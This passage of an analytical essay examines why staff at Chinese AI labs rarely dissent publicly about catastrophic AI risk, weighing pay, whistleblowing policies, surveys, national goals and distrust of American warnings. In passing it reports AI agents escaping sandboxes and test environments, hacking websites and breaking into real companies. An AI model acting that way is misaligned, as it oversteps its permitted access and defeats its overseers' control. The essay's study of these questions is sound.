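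The Hong Kong listings of Zhipu and MiniMax in January 2026 gave some staff a further reason for caution, because a safety scandal would now lower their company's share price. Zhipu is incorporated in China, where company law bars holders of shares issued before a listing from selling them for a year afterwards, so early employees with such shares could not sell before January 2027. But staff at both companies were just as quiet before the listings, and so are staff at DeepSeek, which remains private.

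DeepSeek's ownership makes it harder to separate financial motives from political ones. According to *Mandate of AI*, a state fund for the semiconductor industry was the lead investor when the company reached a $50 billion valuation. If DeepSeek's staff hold shares, the value of those shares may depend partly on keeping a state investor happy.

Money can't explain much of the difference between the countries, because American researchers have also had a great deal at stake. Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's exit agreements, according to The Information. Kokotajlo was ready to lose his shares in OpenAI, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic. But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, and people who have already made money can better afford to quit. Few engineers at Zhipu or MiniMax have probably made that much yet. If having money already does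 make a difference, more of the two companies' former staff should speak out from 2027 on, once they have been able to sell their shares.

### Where an employee could take a concern

Most of the named American dissenters worked on safety, alignment or governance, and Chinese labs seem to employ few people in such jobs. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu listed one safety team with "10+" technical staff. The team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI listed separate groups or projects for dangerous capabilities, oversight, deceptive behaviour and several other subjects.

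As a rough calculation, suppose each of the six Chinese labs has ten safety staff, and that they dissent at a rate of 10 per 1,000 a year, about forty times the overall rate at the three American labs. We would then expect 1.2 cases in two years, with about a 30 percent chance of none. The staff count and the dissent rate are both guesses. Job advertisements might give a firmer count of safety posts, since *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) shows that researchers can collect these advertisements in bulk.

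The *AI Safety Index* also rates whistleblowing policies. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company protects people who report that it deceived outside testers. The Future of Life Institute gave a 0 where it found no information. The table compares the average scores with those from November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and with the number of named dissenters since 2024.

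| Company | Average, November 2025 | Average, July 2026 | Protection for going to the media, July 2026 | Named dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 5 |
| Google (dissenters from Google DeepMind) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 10 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
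| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Zhipu scored zero because outsiders found no policy, but either company may still have one. Zhipu skipped the whistleblowing questions in 2026 and chose "Prefer not to answer" in the previous summer's survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Google has no public policy specific to DeepMind either, but it scored well partly because it answered the questions. Alibaba received half a point for a code of ethics in which it tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate against them. It scored nothing for provisions specific to AI safety.

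The order of events makes it doubtful that good policies produce dissent, even though all the named dissenters in the table come from the three companies with the highest scores. American staff were dissenting before most of these policies were public. In mid-2025, five of the six frontier companies in *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), still published no whistleblowing policy. OpenAI was the exception, but the public policy it cited dates from October 2024, four months after *A Right to Warn*. Anthropic has had five named dissenters, although it scored 0 for protecting people who go to the media.

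Published policies are therefore a poor explanation for the gap in public dissent. They could matter more for reports inside a company, which outsiders rarely learn about. American labs also differ from one another. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, which covers seven frontier labs, found wide differences in what staff can report, how well the labs protect them from retaliation and how independent the reviews are.

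An older case at Alibaba shows what can happen to an employee who goes public. In August 2021 an employee surnamed Zhou accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints, according to the Future of Life Institute. Her post spread on Alibaba's intranet and then on Chinese social media. Alibaba fired the manager, but in November it also fired Zhou for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. It dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case internally. A vice-president who had resigned over the scandal later sued Zhou for defamation.

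Here the employer imposed the penalty, without any visible order from the state. The case is five years old and had nothing to do with AI, but an Alibaba engineer could still conclude that sharing a complaint is risky, because ten colleagues lost their jobs for passing on someone else's. The same engineer might also notice that Zhou's public post got her manager fired when her internal complaints had not.

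American and European insiders can get help from AIWI, a whistleblower support group founded in Berlin, though one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign. No independent group or legal fund for AI whistleblowers is known to exist in China, probably in large part for political reasons. Since 2017, foreign non-profits there have had to register with the police and find an official sponsor. A Chinese engineer who sent internal documents to AIWI could also face legal action under trade-secret laws.

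Researchers also have fewer routes to a large audience. Lambert saw nothing in China that turns scientists into public figures the way the big American podcasts do. But a reader of his essay replied that the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun is an excellent Chinese equivalent, and Liu reached a large audience without an interviewer.

### Telling a norm from fear of the state

Xu, Wang and the corrected version of Lambert's essay all trace the norm back to the political system. It is still worth counting as a separate cause, because a habit can outlast the pressure that created it. If criticism became safe tomorrow, researchers who were only being careful would soon start to speak, but those who had come to believe that such questions are not their business would stay silent.

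A commenter on Lambert's essay offered a reason for the norm that has little to do with fear: Chinese universities teach far less general education than American ones, and their graduates leave social and ethical issues to experts in those fields. If that is right, engineers with a broader education should speak up more often, even under the same government.

Comparing labs would also help isolate the role of workplace culture, because they all operate under the same state. Wang's group kept a private rating of the labs they visited. Researchers talked easily at some and carefully at others, and one lab felt like a state-owned enterprise. Wang won't say which was which. If critical essays and comments came mostly from the relaxed labs, that would suggest workplace culture matters in its own right. So far there are too few such essays and comments to compare.

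For now, career risks look like a weak explanation of the gap between the countries, since Americans face many of the same risks and Chinese researchers can change jobs easily. The idea that a researcher's role ends with building the model is more promising. It could explain the lack of individual essays about catastrophe, which fear of the state explains poorly. But the evidence for it comes from at most a few dozen conversations with people who had good reasons to be polite.

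Studying researchers who were educated in China and now work abroad is a better way to separate the effects of upbringing from those of present danger. Shengjia Zhao, who signed "Pacing the Frontier" as Meta's chief scientist, earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua. But he is only one person, and people who move to California may differ from those who stay in Beijing. Comparing the Chinese-educated share of signatories at each American company with the Chinese-educated share of its staff would provide much stronger evidence, and the signatories' names are already public.

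## Judging whether researchers worry less about catastrophic risk

A simpler explanation is that few people at Chinese labs believe AI could soon cause mass harm or escape human control, so few ever have to decide whether to risk a public warning. This explanation fails if worried staff are about as common at labs in Hangzhou and Beijing as at labs in San Francisco.

A large difference in worry could explain the silence without any effect from the police or the job market, even if some researchers at Chinese labs are worried. With both corrections for headcount, the American rate of dissent implied about 5.7 Chinese cases in two years, so seeing none was very surprising. Suppose worried people are equally likely to speak out in both countries, but worry is only a quarter as common at Chinese labs. The expected number of cases then falls to 1.4, and the chance of seeing none rises to about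 24 percent. If worry is a tenth as common, that chance is about 57 percent.

Researchers might be unworried for different reasons. Some may reject the risk because they think AI will never be that powerful or will always be easy to control. Some may accept the risk but think it is far off in time, or that another lab will face it first. Others may have given it little thought. For the last two groups, the risk has low salience, meaning that it doesn't feel present or pressing, whether or not they would admit it exists. It may take a disaster to persuade researchers who reject the risk, but a stronger model may be enough for those who think it distant, and a talk with a frightened colleague may be enough for those who have given it little thought.

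### What lab staff have said about risk

The most direct evidence comes from the foreign writers' tour in spring 2026. Lingua Sinica reports that technicians at Moonshot told the visitors AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their models because the company had so little computing power. One of them worried more about jobs than about existential risk, and defined AGI as the point when AI could do his job as well as he could. Moonshot was among the most research-minded companies on the tour, so it is hard to attribute these remarks to a sales culture.

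The argument about computing power implies that the danger lies elsewhere, not that it doesn't exist. A technician can believe that a superintelligence would be dangerous but stay calm because he thinks Moonshot lacks the computing power to build one. More chips would remove his reason for calm. The shortage is real, though companies can partly get around it. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

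Researchers at several labs told the visitors that they concentrated on the immediate safety problems of current models. The developer who struggled to stop an agent from hacking websites was dealing with a small case of a system acting against its makers' intentions, but apparently treated it as an engineering fault. Many American researchers would also see it as an early sign of something worse. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a similar contrast. He says Americans fit every safety incident into a story about whether AGI is close, whereas China's political leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Sheehan was talking about leaders, but engineers may differ in the same way.

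Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that China's AI community is less focused on when AGI will arrive or on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a professor from China says that people on the social network Weibo thought such an explosion impossible or years away. The professor adds that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative because they had so little data.

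Calling safety research overrated was slightly rude to visitors who plainly cared about it, which makes the technician's remark more believable. Chinese officials also endorse AI safety, so a technician who wanted only to please would have praised the research. The technician's definition of AGI is weaker evidence, because it was the stock answer that Afra Wang distrusted.

The idea that Chinese researchers have hardly thought about catastrophe is the least convincing. *Topology of "China AI"* profiles H, an engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. H scrolls through X in the morning and debates on LessWrong, the forum where many arguments about AI catastrophe took shape. One engineer is weak evidence, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also describes younger Chinese researchers as following the debate on X closely.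 Many of them have probably encountered the arguments about catastrophe but never found them urgent.

### Surveys of researchers, students and the public

No known published survey reports separately on staff at Chinese frontier labs. The nearest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers worldwide and of students. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked people who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the probability of human extinction. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned students at China's two most prestigious universities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported the greatest worries that researchers named in 2024. All three surveys therefore predate the current generation of agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has newer Ipsos polling of the general public.

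| Survey | When people answered | Sample | Most relevant result | Staff at Chinese frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Median chance of extinction: 10% for those who graduated in Asia, 5% for those from North America and Europe | Possibly some; no separate figure |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 510 students at Tsinghua, 518 at Peking University | 80% expected AI to do more good than harm; 7.5% disagreed | Not targeted |
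| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers, 8% of those who gave a country working in China | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry | Possibly some; no separate figure |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers in interviews | 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks | None; all the frontier labs covered are American |
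| Ipsos, via Stanford HAI | 2022 and 2025 | General public in 30 countries | Share of Chinese who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose 9 points | Not targeted |

The regional figures from 2023 count against the idea that Asian researchers reject the risk. Researchers who had graduated in Asia gave a median chance of extinction twice as high as those who had graduated in America or Europe. But Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many people who graduated in Asia work in California. The doubling may also exaggerate the difference. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and nearly every median in the survey is 5 or 10 percent, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

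Researchers can also believe in a risk without thinking about it much. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a similarly terrible outcome. Less than a year later, O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, and many more named malicious use, misuse or misinformation. The samples differ, but the results suggest that a large minority of AI researchers everywhere think catastrophe is possible and very few consider it their main worry. Paying little attention to catastrophic risk may therefore be normal in the field, with the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic as the exception.

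Splitting the 2024 answers by country would not settle much, because only about 300 respondents worked in China. At the worldwide rate, about eight or nine of them would have named existential risk. If the true rate in China were half that, about four would be expected, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The questionnaire was also available only in English.

Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are closer to the labs, which recruit from both universities. In Corvino and Li's survey, existential risk ranked third among these students' worries about AI, behind surveillance and misinformation, and 60.7 percent thought safe AI would require cooperation between America and China. The students were aware of the danger and also optimistic. People can hold both attitudes, though outsiders often treat them as opposites. In the 2023 survey of researchers, nearly half of those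 who thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

National polls call for the same caution. In a 2022 Ipsos poll quoted by Corvino and Li, 78 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. *China's Last Bus*, an essay in Asterisk, reports that the shares were over 85 percent and under 45 percent by the 2026 AI Index. It also warns that optimism and fear can look alike among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who rushes to learn AI tools may love them or be terrified of losing a job to a colleague who learned them first, and neither feeling is much evidence of how that person views the risk of losing control of AI.

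*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with safety concepts worried least about catastrophe. If Chinese labs have fewer specialists in those concepts, as their small safety teams suggest, that pattern would imply less concern among their researchers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about safety.

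A newer survey of the labs' own staff would be better evidence than all of these. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* continues the series that produced the 2023 figures, but its data are also from 2024. Since then, agents have escaped test environments and broken into real companies, which might have changed anyone's answer to a question about control.

### The follower argument

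On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon's resignation, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested to reporters in Shanghai why Chinese developers might be less alarmed. He said American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, so they might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He added that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he also wanted a balance between development and risk (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). In the version of his remarks on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he expected Chinese companies to reach the same judgement as the leading American companies once their technology had caught up.

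Xu clearly stated the follower argument, that a lab behind the frontier expects others to meet the dangers first. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with his premise. But Xu does not work at any of the six labs, and he hedged nearly every sentence with "maybe". He also has a commercial interest in faster development, which would bring more customers to Huawei, the main domestic supplier of the equipment Chinese companies use to train advanced models.

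Better support for the argument comes from the West. In the study by Field and colleagues, all the participants from frontier companies took the idea of self-improving AI seriously and said that colleagues regularly discussed it. One former lab researcher attributed this to people inside having watched models improve for years while successive arguments for an imminent slowdown failed. Academics were much more sceptical. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These academics had no reason to fear Chinese police, so low concern can accompany distance from the frontier even in a free country. Some of the difference must come from selection, because firm believers leave universities for frontier labs. Participants also said that lab leaders encouraged such discussions, an influence separate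 from how good the models are.

Timing is a bigger problem for the follower argument. Eight of the 18 named American dissenters spoke between April and June 2024, when OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4o or its predecessor. DeepSeek had matched that level by early 2025. If that level of capability were enough to cause alarm, someone at a Chinese lab should have been alarmed by then and has since had plenty of time to say so.

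A defender could answer that being first matters as well as being advanced. In 2024 nobody knew whether the next model would be safe. By the time DeepSeek built a similar model, OpenAI had released its own to millions of people without a catastrophe, which could reasonably reassure a follower. But by the same reasoning, being second should now also give Chinese engineers a warning, because they can read about American agents breaking into outside systems before their own agents are strong enough to do the same.

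Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research institute, offers a different version of the follower argument in Thompson. He calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. He points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both state AGI as a goal and that other labs mention self-improvement on their earnings calls. Yet he thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers that can rely on American work on alignment and security. The developer who borrowed from METR to restrain a web agent relied on American work in this way.

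Xu and Chorzempa would therefore expect different reactions as the gap closes. If Chinese staff are calm because they cannot yet perceive the danger, catching up should frighten them. If they are calm because they expect Americans to solve the problem and publish the answer, they could catch up and stay calm, at least until the Americans admitted they had no answer or stopped publishing.

### How Chinese researchers imagine self-improvement

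Coxon's fear, like that of many American staff, is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the usual American version, this happens entirely in software. Models write code and run experiments, and each generation speeds up the development of the next, so people might have only months to react. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI could be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months.

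In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian writes that many Chinese researchers expect something slower. She finds a common pattern in statements by company founders, professors and scientists at state-backed institutes. Zhipu's Zhang Peng, for instance, would first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system would predict what an action will do, carry it out, and learn from the result. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, also thinks AI needs the physical world to improve itself, because human-made data only contain what people have already expressed. He expects enough rounds of such self-improvement to take AI beyond human intelligence.

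Robots learn by physical trial and error, which takes time. Someone who thinks AI will improve itself this way would expect many years of visible progress, with time to correct mistakes, and could accept nearly everything Coxon believes about superintelligence without sharing his urgency. Qian suspects that circumstances encouraged this theory. A country with many robot makers and too few advanced chips has good reason to hope that robots matter more than chips.

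Her account fits some labs better than others. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu is starting to invest in physical AI but treats coding agents as central. Chinese developers are also automating their own work. MiniMax announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automated coding is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

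So an engineer at MiniMax might spend the day on work that would alarm Coxon and think of it as building a better programming tool. Liu Shengyu came close to seeing the larger pattern at DeepSeek, but he mourned the loss of his craft.

This difference in outlook may not last. Thompson noted that by September 2026, Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May had shown that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Zhipu also plans "complete self-training". The people who carry out such plans will find it harder to think of self-improvement as a slow process that happens in robots.

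### Senior scientists who are worried

Several of China's most prominent computer scientists publicly worry about catastrophe, which is the main objection to the claim that the Chinese field rejects the risk. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-signed a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

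*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three others. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the pause letter too. He later argued that building stronger shields was better than blunting the spear, and he has long expected AGI around 2045. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and his institute does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

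Most of these remarks were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they probably weren't meant to impress foreigners. The essay finds some of the thinking vague and apparently untested by serious debate, and notes that the Beijing academy produces little safety research despite Huang's warnings. It also acknowledges that some scientists may want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. Still, a student at Tsinghua would almost certainly know that respected Chinese scientists worry about AI too.

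What these scientists believe may tell us little about engineers at Moonshot. After visiting the labs, Lingua Sinica doubted that Yao or Gao Wen, another senior computer scientist, spoke for the companies that drive the technology. In the Western interviews, lab staff took self-improvement more seriously than academics did. In China, the best-known worriers are professors and heads of institutes, while the lab staff whom visitors met seemed calm. This is odd if working close to the frontier causes worry. One possible reason is that senior scientists spend more time with worried foreigners. Another is that they can voice concern more safely, in which case some of the calm at the labs is preference falsification, meaning that people misstate their private views in public because of social or political pressure. The foreign visitors had no way to tell whether the calm was sincere.

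The labs' declared ambitions raise a similar objection. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, with speakers including Tang Jie, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Alibaba's Lin Junyang, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). People who aim to build AGI presumably think it possible and powerful, so they probably don't dismiss the risk on the grounds that AI will never amount to much. But their ambition doesn't show that they fear AGI, because a person can want it, expect it and think it will be easy to control. An engineer who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do his job may also be working towards something much milder than what frightened Coxon.

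The best-supported explanation for the researchers' calm is that they think catastrophic risk is far off. This fits the technicians' argument about computing power, Xu's remark and the slow self-improvement that Qian describes. It is also consistent with the warnings of senior scientists such as Huang, who expects AGI in about twenty years. The explanation that researchers reject the risk outright fits poorly with those warnings and with the 2023 survey. How much less worried Chinese lab staff are than American staff is unknown, because the direct evidence comes from a few conversations.

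### As Chinese models catch up

If Chinese researchers worry less because their models are further from the capabilities that alarmed American staff, they should worry more as their labs approach those capabilities. People who train agents should worry first, since they see misbehaviour before anyone else. Moonshot is a good lab to watch because its Kimi K3 model got around a sandbox within months of the lab's technicians calling safety research overrated. Thorbecke notes that in its latest safety framework, the government warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether it could exceed human control, so an engineer who now raised the same question would be repeating an official concern.

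People who had not thought about catastrophe should change even faster, because they need only hear the argument. Coxon's post gave them that chance in September. In the nearly three months since, no one at a Chinese lab is known to have publicly taken up his warning, as Hubinger and Marks did at Anthropic. That is a short time, but the lack of response is slight evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers just hadn't considered the risk.

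Catching up with the American labs could make Chinese researchers more worried, but also make it riskier for them to say so. A researcher who had helped build China's equivalent of Mythos would be more valuable to the company and the state, and officials would have more reason to restrict that person's travel and contact with foreigners. If researchers stayed quiet after their labs caught up, low concern would be a much less plausible explanation than it is today.

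## Judging the effect of national development goals and distrust of American warnings

A worried researcher might keep quiet because a public warning would seem to help the United States. Chinese officials present AI as a means to economic growth and technological self-reliance, and many Chinese commentators see American calls for caution as attempts to hold China back. An engineer at Moonshot who asked for a slowdown would sound somewhat like Dario Amodei, who asked for one in a September 2026 essay that also urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Even without fearing the police or losing a job, the engineer might keep quiet because they expected contempt from colleagues or suspected that the Americans had exaggerated the danger.

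This explanation fails if people elsewhere believe their country is racing a rival and speak out anyway, or if staff at Chinese labs were just as quiet before they came to distrust the Americans.

### AI as a means to national growth

China's biggest AI policy of recent years is "AI+", a programme for using AI across the economy. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the name stands for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. In his account, Xi Jinping expects AI to help a huge number of industries, whereas Americans have always judged it by how close it comes to AGI. Even so, Sheehan thinks AI is now by far the technology that Chinese leaders care about most.

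The State Council, China's cabinet, set the programme's targets in August 2025. It wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also named six priority areas, including science, industry and government.

The AI+ targets measure how widely people use AI, and a factory in Suzhou can meet them with last year's model. In principle, an engineer could ask DeepSeek to delay its next training run without opposing AI+. The goal of self-reliance makes such a delay harder to argue for. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI. A country that stops short of the frontier will keep depending on foreigners for the best models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, as quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*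 (2026).

Officials usually pair development with *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. Xi did so at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, when he called AI an important driver of shared prosperity and common security, according to a Hong Kong government press release (HKSAR Government, 2026). A worried engineer could appeal to *anquan*, but an official could answer that falling behind America also threatens security, and nothing in the pairing establishes whether that threat matters more than the engineer's concern.

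Some Chinese writers describe the stakes much as Washington hawks do. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul how it innovates or risk a decline in power that could even affect its leverage over Taiwan. Sheehan's contrast may describe the leadership well, but Chinese researchers can also find the winner-takes-all view at home.

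### What Amodei asked for, and how Beijing replied

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides a slower pace of AI development, he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He expected these measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). A Chinese reader could therefore conclude from his own words that he wanted to hold China back.

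Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when a reporter asked him about the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could threaten American security. In the Chinese text on 凤凰网, he objected to people spreading "threat narratives", which in context most naturally means talk of China as a threat, so an engineer at Zhipu who warned about loss of control would not have been contradicting him. Several foreign reports nevertheless treated his answer as Beijing's verdict on the safety warnings, and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune story, applies it to the whole American debate.

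The government was also preparing for some of the dangers the Americans described, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). So the official position allows for concern about the technology, but much less for a slowdown on American terms.

State media went further than Guo. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) drew on the executives' arguments, news of their companies and interviews with Chinese analysts, and concluded that the executives' real motive was to keep control of the market. Its best evidence was the gap between what Anthropic asked for and what it was doing. News of the company's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares had come out the day before the essay, and the company had recently signed computing deals worth tens of billions of dollars. Analyst Zhang Xiaorong said the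 leading companies were trying to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that large firms could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while smaller ones would struggle.

Every analyst in the article agrees with its conclusion, so calling it an "investigation" is an overstatement. The argument is respectable, and the reporters could quote David Sacks, a former White House AI official, making much the same accusation. It has held up less well on one point. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that on 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost".

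*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. On that view, nothing an American lab did could count as evidence of sincere fear. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) is milder and treats the question as how to develop and govern AI well. All these articles appeared in English for foreign readers, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wanted those readers to hear than of what engineers at Chinese labs had read.

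### Why technologists turned against the messengers

Irene Zhang's account bears more directly on the labs because it separates Chinese technologists from Beijing's political analysts. She says the two groups came to a similar distrust in different ways. The analysts follow the same feeds, blogs and papers as American policy experts but look for motives in balance sheets and polls. She traces this habit to a conspiratorial outlook that dates from the Maoist decades, and thinks it makes them miss how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs. The technologists grew up in a more international world and, until recently, thought they shared utopian hopes and a practical interest in business with their American counterparts. They are now furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

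At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer, Zhang tried to explain Amodei's worldview to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. She told him that Amodei supported export controls because he believed in liberal democracy, thought AI would multiply national power, and wanted democracies to control it. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it and found such a simple motive almost too implausible to consider.

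Anthropic had given Chinese engineers several reasons for anger before it asked anyone to slow down. In September 2025 it barred companies worldwide that were majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea in an interview with Bloomberg (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). A month later, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Staff at three of the six Chinese labs therefore heard the September warning from a company that had publicly accused their employers of copying it.

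Zhang found the resentment in the replies to Liu Shengyu's post, where commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism and called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". Zhang writes that people in China also viewed Jacob Coxon's resignation sceptically, while it frightened mainstream America. Coxon should have been harder to dismiss than Amodei, because he gave up shares by leaving and accused Anthropic of recklessness instead of promoting it.

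Distrust like this can reduce concern as well as discourage speech. As an invented example, suppose an engineer starts with a 10 percent belief that catastrophe is near, and thinks a lab would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if it were and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. On hearing a warning, the engineer should raise the estimate to about 31 percent. If the engineer instead thinks commercial motives would produce a warning 70 percent of the time even without any danger, the estimate should rise only to about 11 percent. In the second case, the engineer has considered the warning and reasoned correctly, but has learned very little from it because the lab would probably have issued it anyway.

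Lily Kuo of the *New York Times* describes a scepticism that doesn't depend on rivalry. Her report, which The Straits Times carried as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), opens by contrasting Silicon Valley's nightmare of an unstoppable AI with how Beijing might respond: pull the plug, black out the internet and haul in those responsible. Someone who trusts the state to do that has less reason to worry about losing control. Hauling in "those responsible" is less comforting for people in the labs, because it could include the engineer who reported the problem.

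### "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, gave the clearest statement of priorities on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong, two days after Amodei and Altman had published new essays about pace. The *South China Morning Post* first reported his remarks. Faisal quotes him as saying that China should not restrict AI over "one concern or another".

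Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao would make an exception for systems able to go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict. Those are roughly the systems that frighten Coxon. The two disagree over whether to slow the whole field because of them, and perhaps over how soon they will arrive.

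The other speakers also left room for safety criticism. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead of powerful people with vested interests. He recommended civil aviation as a model and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. A ByteDance engineer could repeat all of this to argue for stricter tests and still agree that development comes first, but would have to contradict Gao directly to argue that ByteDance should stop training for six months.

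### How Xinhua covered an American dissenter

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, had also held up aviation as an example. Wang Hongbin reported on his article for Xinhua, the state news agency, the day after it appeared, under the headline *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* ("Departed employee exposes OpenAI's lack of risk awareness") (王, 2026). Wang described Robinson's credentials, his complaint about hurried releases and his proposed remedy. Wang also covered the summer's escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models and the accusation by a researcher leaving Anthropic that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

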